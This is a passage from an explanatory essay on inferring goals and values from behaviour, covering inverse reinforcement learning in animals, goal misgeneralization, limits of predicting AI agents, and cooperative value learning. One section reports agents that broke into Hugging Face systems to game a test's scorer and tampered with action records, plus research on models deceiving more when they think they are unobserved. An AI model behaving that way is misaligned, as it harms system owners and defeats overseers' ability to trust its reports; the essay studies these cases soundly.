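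The algorithm first tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods used to learn an equally transferable reward.

Villin and colleagues assume that they know which features matter to the expert and how consistently the expert chooses. They show that if the expert is less capable than assumed, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. Hong and colleagues found a similar result under their conditions. This result is most useful when the expert is a skilled operator who makes small slips. Someone who has practised for years with objects of one weight may handle a heavier one badly, and the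 algorithm would select the unfamiliar environments in which her shortfall is greatest.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

Biologists have also applied IRL to animals, which, unlike people, can't complain when an algorithm misreads their preferences. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) studied *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. Worms that grow up with food at a certain temperature later move towards that temperature when placed on a surface that is warmer at one end than the other. Worms that have starved at that temperature avoid it.

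Yamaguchi and colleagues tracked the worms and inferred how much they acted as if they valued different conditions. For well-fed worms, this value depended on both the temperature and how fast it was changing, which suggested two strategies, heading efficiently for a particular temperature and moving along a line of constant temperature. For starved worms, the value depended only on the temperature. The researchers also applied the method to worms without certain heat-sensing nerve cells, to find out which cells the strategies depend on.

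The method recovered what biologists already knew, that fed worms seek the familiar temperature and starved ones avoid it. This is a useful check, since an algorithm that found the opposite would be plainly wrong. But it doesn't show that a worm represents a preferred temperature and plans how to reach it. A worm that turned more often whenever conditions got worse would also tend to end up at that temperature. The inferred reward would then summarise where the turning rule leads, just as the reward for the doughnut summarised where temptation led. Biologists who want to describe the worm's strategy may be content with that, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to know what would be good for the worm.

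### Mice in a labyrinth

Mice raise the same problem as the learning viewer, because what they want changes from minute to minute. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses recordings of mice exploring a branching labyrinth with a water spout at the end of one path. Some of the mice were thirsty and others had been drinking freely. Standard IRL assumes a fixed reward function, so a mouse that drinks, wanders off and then goes home looks inconsistent. The paper instead describes the mouse's reward function as a mixture of a few maps, each giving a value to every place in the labyrinth, and lets their proportions change over time. The results were easy to interpret for both groups.

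*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke et al., 2025) presents a model that divides an animal's behaviour into stretches with different reward functions, and lets the value of a place depend on where the animal has just been. A thirsty mouse has good reason to leave a spout it has just emptied, but an observer who assumed each place had a fixed value would misread this as a loss of interest in water. The model described the behaviour of real animals better than similar models that ignore history.

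Each of these additions makes the model more realistic but also harder to prove wrong. A reward function that can change at any moment could explain any path, just as Baker's observers could have explained any route by assuming enough errands. Researchers therefore limit the number of maps and how fast the mixture can change, and they test the model on recordings they didn't use to fit it. These steps guard against fitting accidents in the data but not against misspecification, because a model that mistakes a habit for a desire will still predict the habit very well in new recordings.

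### Checking a reward the animal can't confirm

A better test is to change something that should affect what the animal wants and keep the rest of its situation the same. For example, if the algorithm has found a desire for water, it should assign the spout a lower value for the free-drinking mice than for the thirsty ones. The fed and starved worms allow a similar comparison, but starvation may also change how a worm moves or what it can sense, so a difference between the groups may not come only from what they want.

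Researchers can also change the environment. A mouse that values the water should take a new short cut to the spout once it has discovered one, whereas a mouse that has merely learned a sequence of turns may keep to the old route. Interfering with nerve cells can show which ones a strategy depends on, but again leaves open how to label their role, since losing a cell may remove a preference, a belief about the surroundings or just the ability to act on them.

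Psychologists have long used a test to separate wants from habits in rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. Some rats press much less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. Others, particularly after long training, keep pressing almost as much as before. An IRL algorithm fitted to the original sessions would have inferred the same desire for food in both kinds of rat.

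## Can people tell what an AI system is trying to do by watching it?

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may not be pursuing a goal, and the same could be true of an AI system. A program might steer a figure through a maze because it is working towards the exit, or because it has a long list of reactions that happen to work in mazes. Among unfamiliar agents, AI systems are convenient to study because researchers can run them thousands of times, rebuild their surroundings and look inside them.

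### Does it have a goal?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, which reacts to its inputs according to a rule, with describing it as an agent, which chooses its outputs to reach a goal. Its examples come from Dennett. A falling stone is better described as a device, because physics explains why it follows a parabola and a "want" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. This network is purely reactive, but describing its reactions would take an enormous list of numbers, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win at Go.

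Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. If the observer thinks beforehand that a system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues applied the method to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. A device responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. The odds in the table follow from the likelihoods they report.

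| What the triangle does | Which explanation wins | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and an agent following a simple rule would be unlikely to get there.

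The result depends on the observer's list of possible goals, as it did for the woman who turned around in the street. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. An observer who assumed that agents could change their goals would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, but without that assumption the odds favored a device by about a trillion to one.

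McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that a longer list makes the test harder to run. They interpret a system by attributing to it a belief about its surroundings and a kind of success that it is trying to achieve at least once. An interpretation is permissible if, given that belief, no other behaviour would make success more likely. They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. If the system never acts at random, there is also one under which its actual behaviour is the *only* best behaviour. In this interpretation, which works like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, the system believes that any departure from its behaviour would ruin its chances forever.

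McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests that try to identify agents by their behaviour. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only four goals and accepting that the answer depends on the observer. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find the odd interpretations useful, but their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another.

Their work also shows how a perfectly rational agent can seem to have a false belief. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell at least once, but can't hear it. The robot presses a button that rings the bell nine times out of ten. If the bell rings, the robot ends up in room X, where lever A would ring the bell again. If not, the robot ends up in room Y, where lever B would ring the bell. The rooms look identical to the robot. It should pull lever B, because if it is in room X, it has already succeeded and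 its choice doesn't matter. Someone watching might conclude that the robot thinks it is in room Y, although room X is nine times as likely.

### Trying and succeeding

A language model that fails at a task may not be trying to do it, or may lack the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. This requires testing those abilities separately, because a weak model doing its best can get the same score as a strong one that has stopped trying.

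Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in mazes written out as text. The model could see the whole maze and was told to reach a goal square. It chose worse moves when mazes were larger or had more walls, which could reflect limited ability. But when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance did not change significantly. This is fairly good evidence that the model was responding to the goal rather than following a habit such as going right.

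The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When a maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

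An observer could say that the model wants keys, or that it went to the key because the instructions had explained what keys and doors were for and the key might turn out to be useful. The model may also just have a habit of going to keys, because people in stories and games usually do.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the model. They trained small programs, called probes, to recover information about the maze from the model's internal activity, and found a rough map that included the model's position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A researcher can use such a map to check whether a wrong move was a sensible response to a mistaken picture of the maze, which is hard to tell from the move alone. Someone still has to decide which internal quantities count as beliefs and which as wants, as Armstrong pointed out about the unlabelled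 diagram.

### The coin at the end of the level

A competent agent can have a different goal from the one its behaviour suggests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs from left to right, jumping past obstacles. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

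Getting the coin and getting to the end require the same actions in every training level, so watching the agent in those levels could not show which goal it was pursuing. The researchers knew what they had rewarded, which is more than most observers know, but they couldn't infer from that what the agent had learned to pursue. In another of their games, an agent had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use.

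Moving the coin is the kind of change to the environment that Amin and Singh recommend. It works well once someone suspects that the agent is heading for the end of the level, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants to reach the final wall or just to keep moving right. To find that out, the researchers would have to think of this difference and then test the agent on a level where moving right doesn't lead to the final wall. A language model working on a company's computers has many more things it might want than an agent in CoinRun does, and its developers may not think to test for the right one.

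### When the observer knows the goal but not the beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer with a much easier problem. She knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has complete information about what happens after each of its decisions in familiar surroundings. They ask what she can predict about its choices in new surroundings.

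They assume that the agent acts as if it has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and always chooses the action that this model rates highest. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in familiar surroundings. This second assumption is reasonable for a system with a lot of training, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar surroundings.

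The agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. To rule out an option, she has to show that under every world model consistent with the evidence, some other option scores higher.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1.

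| Patient type | Blood pressure | After treatment 0 | After treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Level 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Level 0 | Well | Ill |
| 4 | Level 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | Level 0 | Ill | Ill |

Treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so an AI that wants patients to get well will prefer treatment 1. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose.

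Types 1 and 4 already have blood pressure at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types, but treatment 0 works only for type 4. Nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with blood pressure at level 1, so the AI's world model might predict anything for them. It could therefore predict that treatment 1 will work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the new patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

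The preference gap is the AI's expected success rate for treatment 1 minus its expected success rate for treatment 0. At the lowest, it is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and at the highest, 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues write out two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. One gives a gap of 0.6, so the AI would choose treatment 1, and the other gives −0.4, so it would choose treatment 0. The observer can't rule out either choice, although she knows the AI's goal and everything it has done. (She can't see which type a patient belongs to, only how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome occurs, but this leads to the same range.)

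She does learn something, because without any evidence the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. She would learn much more if the new situation resembled the old one. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had blood pressure at level 1. Of every 100 patients given treatment 1, 80 had this blood pressure and got well, compared with 20 of every 100 given treatment 0. Only the outcomes for the other 10 in every 100 are uncertain. In the new setting, the AI must expect treatment 1 to work for at least 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 30 per cent. The gap is then at least 0.5, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. With only two treatments, this makes the AI strongly predictable. With a third, she might rule out treatment 0 without knowing which of the other two the AI would choose.

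The theorem is exact for changes of this kind, which fix a variable at a known value. Any option the calculation doesn't rule out is the best one under some world model that fits all the evidence. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of options left. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients' blood pressure will change, she can't rule out any option.

Bellot and colleagues also loosen their assumptions. If the AI's expectations in familiar surroundings can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on their measure, the gap in the example can be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. The AI may also have learned to pursue a close substitute for the patient's health, as the CoinRun agent did with the coin. If this substitute is present at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient is well, the gap can be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing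 about how the substitute relates to health, the range returns to −1 to 1.

Some questions about the AI's beliefs remain open even in familiar surroundings. For example, an observer may want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have done just as well if he had belonged to a different ethnic group. The question is about something that never happened, and Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the AI thinking so. But they show that behaviour puts some limits on how much harm the AI could believe its decisions cause.

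These bounds apply only to an observer who relies on behaviour alone. If she knew more about the AI's world model, perhaps from probes like those in the maze study, she could narrow the range. But a probe would have to reveal what the model expects to happen to patients in a situation that has never come up, which is harder than finding a model's map of a maze.

### Agents that see further than the observer

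In the medical example, the observer could at least work out which treatment was better according to each world model. She may not be able to do this for an agent much more capable than she is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but she can confidently predict that he will win.

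That prediction depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win. Inferring what a stronger agent wants is harder, because the observer can't tell which moves serve which goals. If a player gives up his queen, a beginner may conclude that he is careless or wants to lose, while a grandmaster may see that the sacrifice forces checkmate in six moves. The beginner can be right about chess players in general and still misread this one, because she can't calculate how likely a player who wants to win would be to make that move.

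She could ignore the moves and look at how the games end. If a player reaches checkmate from hundreds of different positions against opponents who are trying to stop him, he probably wants checkmate. This works well when the agent plays many short games, but it can't distinguish between goals that are always reached together, as in CoinRun, where every successful run ended at both the coin and the end of the level. It also helps little with a plan the agent carries out only once, since she would have to wait for the plan to succeed.

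People can sometimes learn concepts that a stronger agent uses. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind.

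This is encouraging, though four players is a small sample, and they were among the best in the world at the game. They also knew from the start that AlphaZero was trying to win. They learned how its moves served that goal, which would make inverse planning more accurate, but they didn't have to discover the goal.

### Inferring a language model's reward function

Language models are a natural test for inverse reinforcement learning because researchers sometimes know the reward used in training and can compare it with the one the algorithm infers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) tried this with fairly small models trained to produce less toxic text. The best reward function their algorithm inferred from the models' output agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time. New models trained on an inferred reward became less toxic by about as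 much as models trained on the original reward.

But Joselowitz and colleagues found that quite different reward functions could explain the same output. The logarithm of each word's probability always fits, but it is as uninformative here as it was for the woman with the doughnut. Finding a more useful reward function requires assumptions about what the model might be trying to do, and the researchers already knew that the answer involved toxicity. A reward function that only penalised swear words might do well on much of the same text but would fail on a politely worded threat.

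*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou et al., 2025) continued this work by inferring a range of possible reward functions and narrowing it with more evidence. It also identifies prompts that are too unlike the earlier ones for the inferred reward to be reliable. This is a more honest way to report the result, but the range can include the right reward function only if the researchers' description of possible rewards allows for it.

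### When the agent writes down its reasons

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Worms and octopuses don't do this, and there is little reason to expect that aliens would. The written reasoning can help an observer a great deal because it may include the agent's beliefs as well as its goals.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded instead that the agents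 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Part of their argument is ordinary inverse planning. Many of the agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason for joining in, based on the agents' reasoning, was to learn about the scorer, but some joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain passwords and equipment the group could share.

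The written reasoning was especially useful where the agents had a false belief, because their actions made sense only to someone who knew what they believed. Some agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and an observer who saw only this would probably have assumed that they were hiding from people. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer, which they wrongly thought would check the records. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

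Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their conclusions because most of the transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, so it could share faults with some of the agents it was analysing. It made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but thinks future investigators probably will.

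About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false records of actions, which the agents had created to test their method. The false records the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could have missed subtler ones. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. This kept them from changing the task, the equivalent of moving the coin, to see whether the agents would still have acted as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models in such cases and examine their training data.

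Researchers disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut the rate at which the company's o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13 to 0.4 per cent in a set of tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on reading and trusting the models' reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure the alignment of AI systems* reports that some of that reasoning contained ordinary words used in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

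The same tests provide some evidence that the reasoning affects what a model does. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested. They deceived more often when researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and less often when researchers added similar ones. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from models noticing the tests, in which case their behaviour in the tests is a poor guide to what they would do when they think nobody is watching.

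## Can a machine learn human values by watching people?

Engineers also face the reverse problem, in which a machine observes people. Value learning aims to have a machine find out what people want and act on it. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes a classic experiment in which an 18-month-old child watched a man carry a stack of books to a closed cabinet, bang them against the door several times and make a puzzled noise. The child went over and opened the doors. A machine that had learned to copy the man's actions would have banged books against the cabinet instead of opening it.

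Copying is good enough when the person is an expert and the machine only has to match her. It fails when the machine has to avoid her mistakes or find a better way than she knows. The machine then has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, which is why value learning aims for a reward function and not just a policy. To do this, the machine needs a source for assumptions like the one the child presumably made, that nobody carries books to a cabinet in order to hit it.

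### The easy goal inference problem

More data may not be enough for a machine to learn what a person wants. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because no real machine will have that much data or computing power, and he thinks it is still wide open.

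Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer much the same table and proved that every reward function fits it. Christiano finds the difficulty in how engineers usually improve a model, which is to make its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts her mistakes, so a machine that acts on it will do exactly what she would have done. To do better than she would, the machine also needs an error model, which marks some of her behaviour as mistaken. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because the behaviour it rules out determines what the machine will treat as her values.

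Suppose a town planner has approved a car park in every new district for 20 years. She may like car parks, or she may underestimate how many people would take the bus. Both explanations predict the same approvals, so a machine watching her can't find out which is right by getting better at predicting the next one. But if the machine designs the next district for her, it will add another car park if it accepts the first explanation and a bus lane if it accepts the second.

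An engineer could try to write the error model by hand. Such models usually treat people as rational agents plus random noise. Christiano accepts that this works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't think it will work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a jumble of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A scientist who asked what the brain is optimising would probably conclude that it is reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants the machine to pursue. Christiano suspects that describing all the ways people depart from their goals would be as hard as describing everything they do.

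Several readers of the essay proposed ways around this. One suggested treating people as agents with limited computing power. If a man declines to have his foot shot off, the machine learns that he values his foot. If he will lose the foot unless he can say whether some distant digit of pi is even, and he gets it wrong, the machine should conclude that he couldn't do the calculation, not that he wanted to be shot. This is a sensible way to weigh evidence, because a choice is better evidence of someone's goals when he understands it. The reply was that the machine's conclusions depend mostly on its prior over kinds of limited agent, and finding that prior is the open problem. People also get easy questions wrong for reasons unrelated to computing power.

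Another reader agreed that modelling every human mistake is about as hard as modelling every human value, but thought the machine might not need to model every mistake. It could give people more and more information about the results of their actions, along with more time to think, then estimate where their opinions would settle. The town planner might change her mind about car parks after seeing the bus figures. This seems promising in her case, but it assumes that longer thought brings people closer to what they want, and whoever chooses the information has a lot of influence over their conclusions.

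The same reader pointed out that a machine could avoid most of the danger by learning only the values relevant to catastrophes. It doesn't have to learn whether people want their new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, as long as it learns not to take control of the city away from them. Someone else suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, the machine should protect her ability to choose for herself. Both are good precautions, but the second depends on the machine detecting that the preference is unclear. After 20 years of consistent approvals, a machine with the wrong error model may treat the town planner's preference as clear and not check.

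### Borrowing the way people read one another

Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he suggests that engineers extract the assumptions in people's empathy modules and give them to the machine, rather than work them out from first principles.

One of his readers objected that this is circular. The machine has to interpret a woman's behavior to learn how she infers what other people want. Suppose she sees a man patting his pockets on a doorstep and decides that he has lost his keys, when he is a burglar checking whether anyone is at home. She would change her mind if she had more information, so the machine shouldn't copy her first judgment. But to choose which of her judgments to copy, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which it was supposed to learn from her.

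Armstrong answered that learning how people infer values would still help, because the machine could apply that method to anyone, whereas learning one woman's values wouldn't reveal her neighbour's. The reader granted that this might save computing power but didn't see how it made the problem easier to solve.

His other answer was to locate preferences in the brain. People constantly imagine situations, real or hypothetical, and label some outcomes in them as better than others. Armstrong calls such a mental model, with its label, a proto-preference. When the woman on her way to the café pictures herself eating a proper meal and thinks of it as the better lunch, she has a proto-preference. It exists in her brain even if she then stops for a doughnut, so a scientist could in principle look for it there. This gets around the impossibility theorem because it uses the algorithm and not just the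 behaviour. It also adds the normative assumption that these labels, once the conflicts between them are resolved, amount to what the person wants.

The reader found this much more specific but still saw gaps. People also model each other. When a crime novelist imagines a murderer for whom the victim's death is a good outcome, her brain contains that label too, and the machine has to attribute it to the murderer, not to her. Her mental models also only have to work for the options she normally considers, so a machine that searches through millions of strange options will find some that her models rate highly by accident.

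Armstrong replied that a preference can be strong for typical cases and weaker for odd ones. "If someone is drowning, I should help them" is very clear when a child falls into a canal. The machine can act on that preference in such a case, even with equipment the person has never heard of, and become more cautious as cases get stranger. That seems right, but the machine would have to judge strangeness as people do.

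The bigger, practical obstacle is finding such models in a brain. The reader predicted that most neuroscientists would say they can't do this now and won't be able to in ten years. Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience was still mostly science fiction. Even so, the reader called this the most promising approach to value learning so far.

### A person who wants to be understood

In the work described so far, the machine watches people go about their business, but someone who knows that a machine is trying to help her has a reason to make her wishes obvious. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats the person and the machine as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is.

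This corrects an oddity in ordinary IRL. A machine that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, and if it adopts their reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, it aims for the person to get coffee. The game also gives the person a reason to teach. Making coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the machine little, so she would do better to show it where she keeps the spare packets and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

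Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that doing what you like best can be a bad way to show what you like. A woman makes two items of stationery, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot assumes that people act this way, so it learns only that she prefers staples, and its average estimate of a paperclip's value is 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50.

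If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00. But the robot then concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The robot's conclusion is slightly wrong, but much closer to the truth than before.

In a larger simulation, a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. A demonstrator who behaved like an expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching visited all the good spots. With three features, the robot's average regret was 11.3 after the expert's demonstration and 0.2 after the teacher's. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3.

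*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) adds a robot that expects people to teach it through their actions. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she can't tell it directly. At one point she waits. If she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach, partly to let the robot know. A robot that expects her to teach it therefore infers from her waiting that she wants soup. An ordinary IRL robot sees the same actions and keeps making salad.

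The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal when there were four recipes. As before, β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions.

| The simulated person | Ordinary IRL | Person teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large unless the person is very erratic. But the simulated person matched the robot's model of her exactly, and real people may not. They may also use a different code from the one the robot expects. A woman with a blue button and a red one could press blue to ask for the blue object, or she and the robot could agree on the reverse. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their method allows both codes and doesn't explain how the robot would know which one she is using.

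Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if a robot wrongly assumes that a person is trying to teach it. In their example, a robot watches a woman walking on the pavement beside a lawn to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is open to everyone, a woman who is just walking will use it about half the time, while a woman who is teaching will always use it, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both will keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is open. After seeing her on the pavement, it lowers this to one third if it thinks she is just walking. If it thinks she is teaching, it lowers the probability to zero, a certainty that is unjustified if she was just walking.

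They prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one, whatever the task. A woman who teaches has adapted to a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, so the two do at least as well as that robot would with a woman who doesn't teach. That robot is already the best partner for a woman who doesn't teach, so she can't do better with one that expects lessons.

The results with real people were less favourable to teaching than the theory. Sixty people moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which took away points, and some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. The robot that expected lessons did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the proof implies, but it did no better than the ordinary robot even with people who were. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this is because people differ in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate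 this for each person made no difference. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what they want, which is a small-scale version of Christiano's complaint about accuracy.

Cooperation has since worked in a much larger setting. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the game *Minecraft* that helps a player build a house without knowing which house the player has in mind. The player could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in mind, compared with fewer than 20 possibilities in earlier work. A simulated player completed 80 per cent of the house in 158 building actions with the assistant's help, and 71 per cent in 200 actions without it. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant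 built the walls too high and the player knocked off one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

The assistant could learn from that one block because it had a good model of how players behave when they want a particular house. Laidlaw and colleagues built this model partly by imitating human players, and they stress that such an assistant needs an accurate model of people. In their game, the goal is a blueprint that the player can see, so nobody has to ask whether the player is right to want that house, as an architect would with a real client.

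Developers often train AI assistants on people's ratings of answers, or their choices between two answers, rather than on observations of how people live. Learning from these judgments also requires a model of how people choose. If a rater prefers a confident wrong answer because she can't check it, a machine that takes her choice as a sign of what she wants will learn to sound confident. Milli and Dragan classify learning from comparisons as a method that assumes people choose nearly as well as they can.

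### Working out values from other values

Even a cooperative person can show a machine only a small part of what she cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as his health. He argues that a machine could make similar inferences because people value many things as a means to something else.

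His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and a helper acting on that might offer her another injection the next day. A better explanation is that she doesn't want flu and believes the vaccine will help. From that, the machine can also infer that she would like her colleagues to stay at home when they are ill, although she has never shown it. In symbols:

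V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

V(o) is how much someone values an outcome o overall, and r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the value she expects from how x turns out if o occurs, minus the value she expects if o doesn't occur. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine will cut her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Its impact is then −10 − (−30), or 20. If she values a sore arm at −5, she values being vaccinated at 15. If she came to believe the vaccine didn't work, she would value being vaccinated at −5.

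This method should be most useful for events that have never happened. A music service can predict what someone will like by comparing them with similar listeners, but no one has a record of how people react to a new kind of catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx thinks a machine could still tell that people wouldn't want one, because it would destroy so much that they value.

The machine still has to find the values it starts from, and it can get those wrong in the usual ways. Miriam may not mind flu and may have had the injection only because the hospital where she works requires it. The method also assumes that people value whatever they believe will serve their goals, which is another assumption about rationality. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when such a belief is false. If a man wants to smoke only because he thinks smoking is harmless, the formula gives cigarettes a high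 value. A machine could recalculate the value using the true risk, but that would mean treating his wish to smoke as a mistake.

### Machines that have read about people

Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people constantly explain what other people want. They may have picked up many of the assumptions that Armstrong hopes to extract, without anyone having to list them. A novel contains thousands of labelled examples like the ones from which Byrnes's alien learned the word "want".

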